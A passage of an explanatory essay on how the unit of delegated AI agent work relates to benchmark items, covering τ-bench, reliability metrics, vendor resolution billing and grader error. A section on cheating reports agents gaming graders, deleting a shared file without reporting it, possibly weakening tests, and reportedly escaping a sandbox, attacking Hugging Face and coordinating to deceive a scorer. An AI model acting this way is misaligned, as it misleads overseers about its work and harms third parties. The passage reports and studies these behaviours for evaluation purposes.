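The best-known benchmark for support agents also treats the conversation as one item. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, described 115 items set in an online shop and 50 set at an airline. (The Greek letter is pronounced "tau" and stands for tool, agent and user.) Several of them worked at Sierra, a company that builds support agents. Each item has four parts:

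- a simulated customer, which is a language model with instructions that the agent can't see
- a written policy that the agent must follow
- tools for looking up and changing records
- a database of customers and their orders or bookings

In one item, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know how much each would save. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one correct final state. The agent passes only if it has returned the bottle, changed nothing else, and mentioned both savings, 54.04 and 41.64, in its replies. The wording and the order of its questions don't matter.

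This grader is quick and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but it can miss a broken rule. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can pass even if it violates the policy by returning the bottle without asking the customer to confirm.

The best model in 2024, GPT-4o, passed 61% of the shop items and 35% of the airline items. Of 36 sampled failures that were the agent's fault, just over half came from wrong details in an action or wrong information in a reply. In another quarter, the agent made the wrong decision, usually because it misunderstood a rule. In the rest, it completed only part of what the customer asked for.

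The researchers also removed the policy from the agent's instructions. GPT-4o's score in the shop fell only from 61% to 57%, so it had probably relied mostly on common sense. At the airline, where the rules on baggage and cancellations are harder to guess, its score fell from 33% to 11%.

Two of the failures show that a customer's approval can be weak evidence that the agent acted correctly. In one, the simulated customer accepted the agent's recommended lamp without checking whether it had the features she had asked for. In the other, the customer, like most real customers, didn't know the shop's exchange rules. She approved the exchange of one item, but the shop allowed only one exchange per order, so she could no longer exchange her second item.

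### Success on every run

A support agent gets one chance with each customer, so its average success rate over many attempts can be misleading. Yao and colleagues proposed a stricter measure, pass^k (read "pass hat k"), which is the chance that an agent succeeds on all of k separate runs of the same task. Coding research often uses pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. That measure suits a programmer who can try several patches and keep the best, but a customer who gets a wrong refund can't choose a better run.

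To estimate pass^k, researchers run each task n times and count the successes, c. The estimate for the task is the number of ways to choose k of the successful runs, divided by the number of ways to choose any k runs:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

If an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 runs of a task, its pass^4 on that task is 15/70, or about 21%. The benchmark's score is the average of these per-task values.

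How fast the score falls with k depends on how the failures are spread. Take three agents that each pass 80% of single runs:

| Runs that must all succeed (k) | Every task succeeds 80% of the time | Half the tasks always succeed, half succeed 60% of the time | Four tasks in five always succeed, the fifth always fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 64% | 68% | 80% |
| 4 | 41% | 56% | 80% |
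| 8 | 17% | 51% | 80% |

Each of the three agents gives bad service to the same number of customers. But the shop can find out which requests the last agent always fails and send those to an employee. It can't do this with the first agent, because any request could go wrong on any day.

GPT-4o's score in the shop fell from 61% when it had to succeed on one run to below 25% when it had to succeed on all eight. If every task had been equally hard, the score would have fallen to about 2%. The agent must therefore have been fairly dependable on some tasks and poor on others, much as GPT-5 was on METR's tasks.

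### Newer versions and scores

In the original benchmark, the customer only talks. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a phone company whose customers also have to act. The agent might ask a customer with no mobile data to check whether her phone is in airplane mode, and the simulated customer then uses her own tools to look at a simulated phone and change its settings. Agents succeeded about 20 percentage points more often when they controlled both the phone and the account than when they had to guide a customer through the same repair.

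This customer can check more of the work than the one with the refund, because she can see whether her phone works. If she tries the connection after each suggestion, each test would end a unit under a strict count. But she can't see what the agent has changed on her account.

Sierra released a third version, *τ³-Bench*, in March 2026, adding a test of agents on the phone and a set of banking tasks. On the phone, one misheard letter in a name can stop the agent from identifying the customer, and then nothing later in the call can succeed. Sierra reports that the best voice agent improved from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026, compared with about 85% for the best text agents.

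The banking tasks are harder because the agent has to find the rules itself among 698 documents. An average task needs information from about 19 of them and takes 9.5 tool calls, as Sierra's *τ-knowledge* page explains. The best scores so far are:

| Best system | One run | All of four runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2, at release in March 2026 | 25.5% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5.5, later in 2026 | 37.4% | 20.6% |
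| Qwen3.8 Max, the highest score on Artificial Analysis | 51.3% | not given |

The last figure comes from Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* page, where two other models are within a point of it. The test conditions may differ from Sierra's. At release, even an agent that was given the right documents passed only about 40% of the tasks, so finding them is only part of the difficulty. Some agents did everything the customer needed but failed because they also did something she hadn't asked for, such as filing a fraud report when she wanted a replacement card.

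In September 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the banking tasks in its overall index with AutomationBench-AA, a set of 657 business workflows that includes support work. GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5% with partial credit for each objective it met, but completed only 41.6% of the workflows in full without breaking a rule. The full-completion rate is more relevant to a customer who needs both a refund and a new card.

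*τ^τ-Bench* (2026), a different kind of successor, expands the unit task to building a whole support system. The AI has to piece together the company's rules from manuals and other business records before it builds the support agent, and a misread rule could affect every conversation that agent handles.

All of these scores depend on flawed simulations of customers. Barres and colleagues found errors in 40% of the simulated customer's conversations in the original shop, 12% of them critical, compared with 16% and 6% at the phone company. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) argues that language models are unreliable stand-ins for human users, and *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) measured how differently the two behave on the original 165 tasks. So a score of 80% doesn't mean 80% of a shop's real customers would get the right result.

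### The reliability study

A group at Princeton University used the airline tasks to ask how support agents fail, as well as how often. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, took their criteria from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where an average success rate is not enough to get a system approved. They divide reliability into four dimensions, with twelve metrics in total:

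| Dimension | Question | Example of a metric |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency | Does the agent do the same thing each time? | How often repeated runs end the same way |
| Robustness | Does it cope when conditions change? | Success after someone rewords the request |
| Predictability | Can it tell when it is likely to be wrong? | Whether its stated confidence matches its success rate |
| Safety | How much harm do its failures do? | How often it breaks a rule, and how badly |

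Each task gets a score for consistency of outcome, (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all succeed or all fail, and 0.36 if four succeed. An agent that fails every run therefore gets a perfect consistency score. The researchers intended this because they wanted to measure reliability separately from ability.

The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on GAIA, the question-answering benchmark, and on 26 of the airline tasks, leaving out the other 24, in which an earlier audit had found errors. Each model attempted every task five times. They also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data, and made tools fail at random.

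Accuracy rose much faster than reliability over those two years. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Most models handled failing tools well, but some did noticeably worse when the same request was reworded. That is a serious weakness in a support agent, since one customer will write "cancel my subscription" and another "end my plan".

The apparent pace of progress depends partly on the scale. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. But the best agent falls 0.13 short of a perfect reliability score of 1, less than half the worst agent's shortfall of 0.31. The score also gives equal weight to very different things, such as whether an agent's outcome is the same each time and whether its cost is the same.

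The safety results don't depend on that combined score, because the researchers report them separately. A language model checked the record of each airline conversation for four kinds of violation: unauthorised changes, wrong charges or refunds, failure to verify the customer's identity, and giving in to attempts to get around the policy. The newest models broke far fewer rules than the old ones, but wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation for every model.

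Customers are likely to report only some of these mistakes. Someone who gets £25 instead of £40 will probably complain, but someone who gets £60 probably won't. A shop that relies on complaints to find wrong refunds will underestimate how many there are, and will miss mainly the ones that cost it money.

Rabanser and colleagues think how reliable an AI system must be should depend on whether a person reviews its work. A coding assistant that succeeds on 90% of tasks can be useful because a programmer reads its output first. A support agent's output is the final action, so a 10% failure rate means 10% of customers get the wrong result.

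In *New Paper*, a blog post about the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that high-stakes unsupervised work needs an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before reliability stops being a separate concern. At that accuracy, a shop with 1,000 conversations a day would have between one failure a day and one every hundred days. The three researchers acknowledge that reliability would reach 100% in about three years if it kept improving at a constant rate, but they don't expect this because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

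### When a company counts a problem as resolved

Unlike a benchmark, a real support department has no correct final state to compare an agent's work with. Companies that sell support agents still need to decide what to charge for, so their billing rules contain a working definition of a finished unit.

Intercom charges each time its agent, Fin, produces an "outcome", and at most once per conversation. The usual price is $0.99, though it is $9.99 when Fin finds a sales lead that meets the company's criteria. Sher, in *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, explains which cases count:

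| What happens | Does Intercom charge? |
| --- | --- |
| The customer replies that the answer helped | Yes, as a confirmed resolution |
| The customer leaves after an answer without asking for more help | Yes, as an assumed resolution |
| The customer later returns to the same conversation for more help | No, Intercom removes the charge |
| Fin asks a question and the customer never replies | No |
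| Fin hands over to an employee because its procedure tells it to | Yes |
| Fin hands over because the customer asks for a person or seems frustrated | No |

Intercom treats a customer's silence as success if Fin's last message was an answer. Sher confirms that this includes a customer who leaves frustrated with the answer, unless Fin detects the frustration and hands her over.

A customer's silence is weak evidence that the answer helped. Suppose that of 100 customers who get an answer, 30 say it helped, 20 ask for more help and 50 leave without replying. The resolution rate is 80% if the silent customers are counted as resolved. If only four fifths of them had what they needed, the true rate is 70%, and if only half did, it is 55%. The shop can't tell from the conversations alone which figure is right, but it could find out by contacting a sample of the silent customers or looking at what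 happened to their orders.

In a forum post, *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, an Intercom customer described looking at 16 conversations that Intercom had marked as resolved by Fin and judged that Fin had not solved 9 of them. This is one company's complaint, so it doesn't establish how common the problem is.

Zendesk, a competitor, has a stricter rule for billing. It waits until a customer has been inactive for 72 hours, and if the customer has given no feedback, a language model evaluates the conversation, according to Zendesk's *About automated resolutions for AI agents*. Zendesk doesn't charge for conversations that fail this check. In May 2026, it began calling a resolution "contained" if the agent handled it with no employee involved, and "verified" if there was also some sign that the customer was satisfied, according to its *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026). Zendesk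 charges only for verified resolutions.

But its headline resolution rate now includes both verified and contained conversations. Suppose a shop has 1,000 conversations, of which 400 are verified, 200 are contained and 400 are neither. This change would have raised the shop's rate from 40% to 60% with no change in the agent's work.

Zendesk's automated check covers only the text of the conversation, so it doesn't show whether a refund the agent promised was ever paid. τ-bench avoids this problem by checking the database, and a shop could do the same by comparing a sample of conversations with its payment records.

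Neither company's unit is the customer's whole problem. If the customer with the missing £40 returns to her old conversation with Fin, Intercom removes the first charge. Sher's rule doesn't cover customers who start a new conversation, so the shop might pay for two resolutions of one problem. Intercom uses a stricter definition in *Autonomous Resolution*, where the agent has to carry out the necessary actions and then confirm with the customer that the problem is solved.

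### Is a hand-off a success or a failure?

Whether a hand-off to an employee counts as a completed unit depends on what the shop told the agent to do. Suppose the shop wants an employee to decide every refund above £200, and the agent only has to identify the customer, collect the details and pass them on. If the agent does this correctly, it has completed its unit, and the employee's decision is a human check. If the agent was supposed to make the refund itself and gave up, the hand-off is a failed attempt, though much less harmful than a wrong refund.

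Intercom's billing roughly follows this line, since it charges for a hand-off that a business has built into a procedure but not for one that the customer demands. One reason Intercom gives is that some businesses need a person to take part for compliance. Zendesk classes conversations that an employee finishes as "assisted escalation" and doesn't count them as resolved.

τ-bench gives its agents a tool for transferring the customer to a person. An agent that transfers a customer it should have helped leaves the database unchanged and fails the item.

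A resolution rate alone doesn't show how many of the unresolved cases were handed over correctly and how many the agent got wrong. One agent might resolve 70% of cases, correctly hand over 25% and get 5% wrong, while another resolves 70%, hands over 5% and gets 25% wrong. Most shops would much prefer the first, so they should count correct hand-offs separately from both resolutions and errors.

An employee who takes over from the agent may be too late to stop mistakes the agent has already made, such as sending a refund to the wrong card.

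### Choosing from approved answers

A shop can also reduce the amount of unchecked work by not letting the agent write its own answers. *Staged Linguistic Seeding* (Yoon and Park, 2026) describes a Korean contact centre that does this for a car company and an electronics company. People approved 319 answers in advance. When a customer asks a question, the system returns one of these answers word for word, asks for clarification, declines to answer, or transfers the customer to an employee.

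The unit is then a single choice from a list. A person has checked the text of every answer, but nobody checks whether the system chooses the right one for each customer. The 319 approvals also take far less work than reviewing every conversation, since the system has handled about 74,000 requests. But a mistake in an approved answer would affect every customer who receives it.

Yoon and Park compared this system with language models that wrote their own answers from the same material. In 136 cases where the system found the right entry, a second model judged that 7% of one model's answers and 13% of another's contained claims the material didn't support. An approved answer can't contain an invented claim, because the system adds nothing to it.

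The system can still choose the wrong answer, because customers ask for the same thing in very different ways. Someone who asks how to set her GPS to get there wants the showroom's address, but her question may share no important word with "where is the showroom?" With only one standard wording of each question to match against, the system chose the right answer about 60% of the time. People then listed the different ways a customer might express each need, a language model turned these lists into thousands of example questions, and people removed the bad ones. With these examples, the system chose correctly 88% of the time for electronics and 93% for cars.

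Those figures may be too high for real callers, because the test questions came from the same process as the examples. Between 7% and 12% of the test questions still got an answer to a different question. A customer would probably notice many of these errors, since an answer about opening hours is no use to someone who asked about a warranty. An invented detail in an otherwise good answer is much harder to spot.

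Deciding when not to answer was harder. In a sample of 6,000 real questions, 59% needed a clarification, a refusal or a hand-off. When a person and a language model independently relabelled 300 of them, their labels barely agreed with the originals. The system reportedly "contained" about 89% of requests in ordinary use but, as with Zendesk's figures, this doesn't necessarily mean it solved them.

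Approved answers work for questions such as when a gift card expires, but not for refunds. For those, the shop could build more of its rules into the tools. τ-bench's tools already reject a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile, although the agent still has to work out how many bags an airline passenger must pay for. If the shop's refund tool capped refunds at what the customer had paid, the agent couldn't refund £60 for a £40 card, but it could still refund £40 to someone who wasn't entitled to a refund.

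## Why the unit is usually the task that was benchmarked

People mostly ask code agents for patches, and the best-known coding benchmarks consist of patches. Support agents handle conversations, and τ-bench scores conversations. The match is looser for research agents, because people ask for reports while many benchmarks ask for a single answer. Three kinds of agent are a small sample, and nobody seems to have surveyed deployed agents to see how often the unit and the benchmark item coincide. Still, there is an argument that they usually should:

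1. It is sensible to leave work unchecked only if we know how often the agent gets such work right.
2. To know that, somebody has to score repeated attempts with a fixed start, a fixed end and a grader.
3. A benchmark supplies all of these, and often nobody has them for any other size of work.
4. Developers train and tune their models on similar tasks, so the models do best on work of that kind.

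If all this is true, sensible people will tend to hand over pieces of work about the size of a benchmark item.

### Trust without a success rate

People often leave AI work unchecked without figures to justify it. Claude Code's most experienced users let it run with full automatic approval about twice as often as new users do, and their confidence probably didn't come from a benchmark. Companies can be just as informal. In a survey of 27 companies with AI products in *AlphaEval* (2026), 63% had little confidence that updating the model improved their product, and about a quarter had no explicit criteria for evaluating it.

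A programmer can also judge an agent from experience. If she has seen it fix 20 bugs in a row, she has a rough estimate of its success rate, even if she never calculates it. This evidence is weaker than it may feel, since 20 successes out of 20 only make her 95% confident that the true rate is above 86%. But she can get this kind of evidence for work of any size, so it gives her no reason to choose the task size used in the benchmark.

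When a failure would do almost no harm, a user doesn't need a success rate. The developer who let his agent "run wild" on prototypes, for example, could throw away any that were bad. A more defensible premise is that people need evidence of reliability in proportion to the harm a failure would do. A benchmark is one possible source of that evidence.

### What measuring a success rate takes

METR runs an agent six times on each task in its suite, with a limit on time and text, for a total of about 1,000 runs. Software scores the runs, and several people then review any that look like cheating. This takes at least one or two weeks, even though the tasks already exist.

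The gift-card shop could measure a success rate without a fixed start by counting how many of 500 different support conversations ended correctly. It still needs a grader, such as an employee who compares the conversations with the payment records.

The shop can't compare models fairly this way. If its success rate drops from 90% to 85% in the week of a model update, the new model may be worse, or Christmas shoppers may have brought harder problems. Giving both models the same tasks would settle this. A fixed start matters more for choosing between models than for deciding whether to trust the one already in use.

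### Companies that measure their own work

*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) combines a survey of 86 deployed systems with 20 detailed case studies. Only 5 of the 20 teams had built a benchmark for their own work. The others relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which give different users different versions and compare the results. An A/B test can show that a new version is better than the old one, but it gives a success rate only if somebody has defined success.

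Some teams had good reasons for not building a benchmark. In regulated fields, collecting and labelling examples could take months. An AI insurance agent's mistakes became apparent only later, through financial losses or delays in approving patients' treatment. Coding was a rare exception, because compilers and tests check code quickly.

Most companies do seem to lack a benchmark for their own size of work, but they don't necessarily adopt the size of a public benchmark's items instead. In the survey, 68% of deployed agents took fewer than 10 steps before a person had to intervene, while research prototypes took many more. The study suggests that teams kept the runs short for reliability. Not every intervention is a check, and agents have improved a lot since 2025, but the typical unit in these companies was probably smaller than a patch.

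When companies do measure their own work, their units can also shape the benchmarks. *AlphaEval* consists of 94 tasks that its researchers built from the requirements of companies already using agents. If those tasks match the companies' units, it is because the researchers copied the units.

### Training on work that software can grade

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a task many times, software grades the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the behaviour that succeeded. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* credits this method with many of the recent gains in reasoning.

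A training task of this kind has a starting state, an instruction and a grader, just like a benchmark item. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built a grader for agents that operate a web browser. They point out in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* that an unreliable grader would spoil both benchmark scores and training.

In the production study, 14 of the 20 teams used a model exactly as its developer supplied it, so their agents' strengths depended heavily on what the developer had chosen to train it to do.

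Models plausibly do better on benchmark-like work than on other work of the same length. OpenAI's agents succeeded far more often at some kinds of research work than at others, though that doesn't show whether training was the reason. The evidence here doesn't show that models do best on work of the benchmark's size. Models generally succeed less often on longer tasks, so an agent that can write a patch will usually be even better at changing one line.

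Skill also carries over to work that developers can't easily grade. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, tracks how often agents produce acceptable work on real freelance projects. According to IT Brew, the best rate rose from 2.5% to about a fifth in a year. Most of those projects would be hard to grade with a simple program, so training on gradable tasks has probably helped with other work too. The best rate is still far below the best models' scores on popular benchmarks.

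### Issues and tickets came first

A simpler explanation for the match is that the unit and the benchmark item both come from how people already divided their work, and neither produced the other. Programmers resolved issues and support staff answered tickets one at a time long before anyone made benchmarks of them. Benchmark designers used these pieces because the records already existed, and companies gave the same pieces to agents because their staff already worked that way.

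There is some evidence for this in both benchmarks and deployments. SWE-bench's items come from issues that people had already resolved. In the production study, four of the five teams with their own benchmarks had built them from existing material such as logs, test cases and support tickets. In deployment, 16 of the 20 teams had their agents follow a workflow that people laid out in advance, which the study attributes to companies adapting their existing processes.

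The two explanations lead to different predictions for benchmarks whose tasks were never anyone's job. For example, people wrote BrowseComp's questions to be hard to answer and easy to grade. If benchmarks determined the unit, we would expect people to give research agents mostly obscure questions with one short answer. But Google sells its research agent as a way to get a report overnight, and analysts were writing reports long before such agents existed.

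Many other benchmarks don't resemble anyone's job either. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from papers published between 2018 and 2024. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and about 41% included some artificial ones, such as questions about what the characters in an invented conversation believe, which hardly anyone delegates. Most of these benchmarks were not designed for agents, so this is only weak evidence for the common cause.

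The benchmark argument is right that grading matters. Software projects already had tests, which made it easy to turn issues into benchmark items and less risky to give them to an agent. Insurance claims were just as well established as a unit of human work, but they had no such quick test. Perhaps people delegate work in pieces the size of existing human tasks, starting with those that are easiest to grade.

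The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If benchmarks determine the unit, a popular new benchmark of week-long projects should lead people to delegate week-long projects. If the organisation of human work determines it, units will grow only when companies change how they divide and review that work. The second explanation fits coding better, because the patch is probably still the usual unit wherever people review code before merging it, even though coding benchmarks have already moved to larger items.

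### When the benchmark score doesn't carry over

Suppose the shop reads that an agent passes 80% of the items in a coding benchmark. The shop's own success rate with the agent could be much lower, especially if it asks for a whole website and each benchmark item was a single patch.

The shop's work is also messier. METR describes its own tasks as much "cleaner" than real work, which often involves other people and has goals that software can't score. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when an automatic grader scored it.

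Then there are the grader's own mistakes. Suppose an agent really succeeds at a share S of the items, and the grader accepts a share a of the bad results and rejects a share d of the good ones. The agent's score will be

score = S(1 − d) + (1 − S)a

Rosset and colleagues found that two earlier graders for web-browsing agents accepted at least 22% and 45% of failed attempts. Their own grader brought this down to between 1% and 8%. Here is what such errors would do to the score of an agent that really succeeds 60% of the time:

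| Bad results accepted | Good results rejected | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0% | 60% |
| 22% | 0% | 69% |
| 45% | 0% | 78% |
| 22% | 15% | 60% |

In the last row, the two kinds of error cancel out, so the score is correct even though many individual verdicts are wrong. The score would therefore be a poor guide to which jobs the shop can safely delegate. Real graders make both kinds of error. The SWE-bench maintainers would have rejected about half the patches that passed the tests, and *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) cites an audit in which test suites rejected correct solutions.

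Some graders don't check the outcome. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) describes MedAgentBench, a benchmark in which an agent has to update medical records. The software reports that the agent's change went through, but no record changes, and the grader scores the agent's message instead. A high score therefore doesn't establish that the agent can update a record correctly.

### Do benchmarks measure what they claim to?

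In psychology, construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. In Bean and colleagues' review, only 53% of the papers gave any evidence that their benchmark had construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

One of their examples is AIME, a school mathematics contest that doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's score on it is therefore weak evidence of how well the model handles larger numbers. Similarly, an agent's score on tidy, well-described bugs may be weak evidence of how well it handles a bug that a customer reports in one angry sentence.

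*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) argues that a score of 82% doesn't show that an agent has 82% of the intended ability. For the five widely used benchmark configurations it examined, nobody had measured how well the grader's verdict reflects that ability. A program that checks a database gives the same verdict every time, but it can be consistently wrong about whether the customer got what she needed.

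Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter condition in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, that it must be impossible to earn the score without the ability. They used a language model to audit 2,385 records of agents' runs on 15 benchmarks, looking for scores that agents had earned some other way. On Frontier Science, a set of research problems from OpenAI, 67% of the successful runs had misleading scores. The agents mostly found the published papers and copied from them instead of working out the answers. In a subset that people labelled by hand, runs that closely matched the source paper averaged 0.85 out of 1, and the rest averaged 0.40.

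The problem was much rarer on most other benchmarks, and the auditors found no misleading scores on five of them. On SWE-bench Verified they found 23 in 106 runs, but they had chosen runs that looked suspicious, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower. The auditing model also missed about a quarter of the copied answers that people had found on Frontier Science.

It can be hard to say whether the agent did anything wrong. One speed test used the same inputs for the warm-up and the timed run. The agent's code saved its answers during the warm-up and looked them up during the timed run. Programmers often save results this way, but here it meant that the test no longer measured the algorithm's speed. In another case, a grader gave full marks to an empty submission without any trick by the agent.

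NIST, the US standards agency, calls it solution contamination when an agent solves a task with information it wouldn't have in a realistic setting. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to apply the score to their own unit. The shop's voucher bug, for example, has no published fix for the agent to find.

### How often agents cheat

Cheating, or reward hacking, means satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that developers can't train on them.

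Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios take place in 11 simulated environments and that the agent attempts each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

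| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences in the table may be due to chance. The plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan paid for the tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

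We can't correct a benchmark score by subtracting these rates. Gray Swan's scenarios test how agents respond to a chance to cheat, and another benchmark may offer fewer chances or block them. An agent may also cheat on an item it could have solved honestly.

Low rates still matter for long units, because they contain more chances to cheat. If an agent has 20 such chances in one unit and takes each with a probability of 4.1%, it will cheat at least once in about 57% of units. At 0.8%, it will do so in about 15%. (This treats the chances as independent and as tempting as Gray Swan's.)

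Other tests give very different rates. CheatBench, from the Center for AI Safety, counts shortcuts such as using a hidden answer key. IT Brew reports CheatBench rates of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for the next most honest model, and 75% or more for Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek models. One of the benchmark's researchers said an instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes be enough to manage the problem, so the rate probably depends a good deal on how the agent interprets the rules.

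Training on gradable tasks may itself cause cheating. Gray Swan, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, says that if training rewards a model whenever its work passes a check, the model may learn to pass the check without doing the work. Thaman (2026) tested 13 earlier models in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* and found cheating rates from 0% to 13.9%, which varied sharply with the style of training. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning, had the highest rate. So the training that makes agents good at benchmark-like work may also make their scores on it less trustworthy.

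Evaluators can remove cheating from a score only if they notice it. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model tested for cheating tried it at least sometimes in cybersecurity evaluations. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less. When asked afterwards, models described their actions as wrong less than half the time. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) warns that human inspectors and model judges can both be unreliable at finding cheating, so the benchmark plants shortcuts whose use software can detect.

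Cheating can also do damage outside the test. According to Faisal, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark in July 2026 escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 of the agents had exchanged messages about how to deceive the automatic scorer.

The shop's own checks may be easier to cheat than a benchmark's. SWE-bench hides its grading tests from the agent, but the shop's agent can usually read and edit the shop's tests. If the shop tells the agent to make the voucher tests pass, it could weaken a test instead of fixing the bug, though a programmer who reads the patch might notice.

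### What "usually" can support

A first guess at the size of the unit hardly depends on which explanation of the match is right. Someone who knows only that a company uses a support agent can reasonably guess that its unit is a conversation, whether the company took that unit from a benchmark or from the way its staff already worked. The guess will be too large if people intervene every few steps, as they did with most agents in the 2025 survey, and too small if an automated check can replace most of the reading, as with formal proofs.

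The reason for the match matters more when a company wants to use the benchmark score. If companies chose their units because benchmarks had shown that agents were reliable at that size, the match would suggest that they had looked at the evidence. If companies and benchmarks both followed the old division of human work, a company may have delegated whole conversations without looking at any evidence. In either case, the matching size makes the benchmark score relevant but doesn't show how well the agent will do on the company's own work. An agent that passes 80% of benchmark patches might get 80% of a company's patches right, or 50%.

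## How to find the unit task of a given system

To find a system's unit task, we need its logs, a few conversations with the people around it, and some statistics. The procedure has nine steps:

1. List from the logs every point where a person looks at the work.
2. Strike out the looks that could not change the result.
3. Mark the stretches of work that remain between the others.
4. Split any stretch that is a batch or contains an irreversible action.
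5. Write down the start, the end and the success criterion of each unit.
6. Find the nearest benchmark item and list the differences.
7. Measure the success rate on the organisation's own cases.
8. Decide which units need a final review.
9. Repeat all this when the model, the tools or the policy change.

In this invented example, an engineering firm has an agent for employees' expense claims. The agent reads each claim, emails the employee if a receipt is missing, works out what the firm's policy allows, and approves the payment. It handles 1,000 claims a month, 900 of them for £500 or less. Real agents do similar work. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) catalogues one that checks expense reports against company policy and another that reads receipts.

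### From the logs to the units

The firm finds five points where a person looks at the work. It has to interview people as well as read the logs, because a log may record that someone opened a page but not whether she read it. The log also does not show when someone checks claims in a downloaded spreadsheet.

| Who looks | What she sees | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The employee | The agent's request for a missing receipt | Before approval |
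| The finance manager, for claims above £500 | The claim, the receipts and the proposed payment | Before payment |
| The payments clerk | The night's total and the number of claims | Before payment |
| The line manager | A notice that the agent has paid the claim | After payment |
| The auditor | 50 claims a quarter, with receipts | Up to three months after payment |

The line manager and the auditor look too late to stop the payments, so the firm rules them out. The clerk can stop them, but she can learn almost nothing about any one claim from a total. She would notice £4 million, but probably nothing smaller.

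The employee is harder to classify. If the agent asks for a taxi receipt and she replies that it is on page two, she has corrected the agent's work. But she has checked only part of it, like the gift-card customer who agrees to her own refund, so for the firm only the finance manager's review counts as a human check.

A claim above £500 is therefore a unit that runs from submission to the finance manager's decision, with a final review. If the agent then enters the payment itself, that is a second, very small unit. No checks are left for the smaller claims, so their unchecked stretch began the day the firm switched the agent on.

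That stretch is a batch of separate units, one per claim, because one employee's hotel bill has nothing to do with another's train fare. The agent may search old claims for duplicate receipts, but it is only looking up information, which doesn't make the claims one unit.

Payment is the irreversible action, or nearly so. In the US, a company has 48 hours to cancel a transfer through the ACH bank network and five days to start reversing it, according to Kim's *How AI is changing the fight against invoice fraud*. Payment usually comes at the end of a claim, so most claims are one unit. But sometimes the agent pays for the items that have receipts and waits for the rest, and then the claim contains two units, one for each payment. The agent's emails asking for receipts don't end a unit, because nobody relies on them.

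To keep the rest simple, assume that the firm stops making part payments. The unit is then one claim of up to £500, which the firm defines as follows:

- **Start:** the employee submits the claim.
- **End:** the bank has the payment on record, or the agent has closed the claim without paying.
- **Success:** the agent pays exactly what the policy in force that day allows, with a valid receipt for every item that needs one, and doesn't ask for a receipt it already has.

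"Approved" in the agent's log would be a poor choice for the end of the task. Xu and colleagues distinguish four stages: the agent has attempted an action, the software has accepted the call, the effect has reached the target system, and someone or something has checked the effect against the requirements. A payment can get stuck between any two of these stages. The firm also needs a rule for when an employee never sends the missing receipt, such as closing the claim after 30 days.

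The words "in force that day" are included because limits change. *EnvOS* (2026) has a benchmark item in which an agent approves a health-insurance claim, and the limit that applies is the one on record at the moment of approval.

### Two ways to get the count wrong

Suppose the agent makes about 25 tool calls per claim, and the firm finds 6 bad claims in a sample of 300, each caused by one bad call. Counting each tool call as a unit, instead of each claim, makes the failure rate appear to fall from 2% to 0.08% (6 in about 7,500), but the same six employees were still paid the wrong amount.

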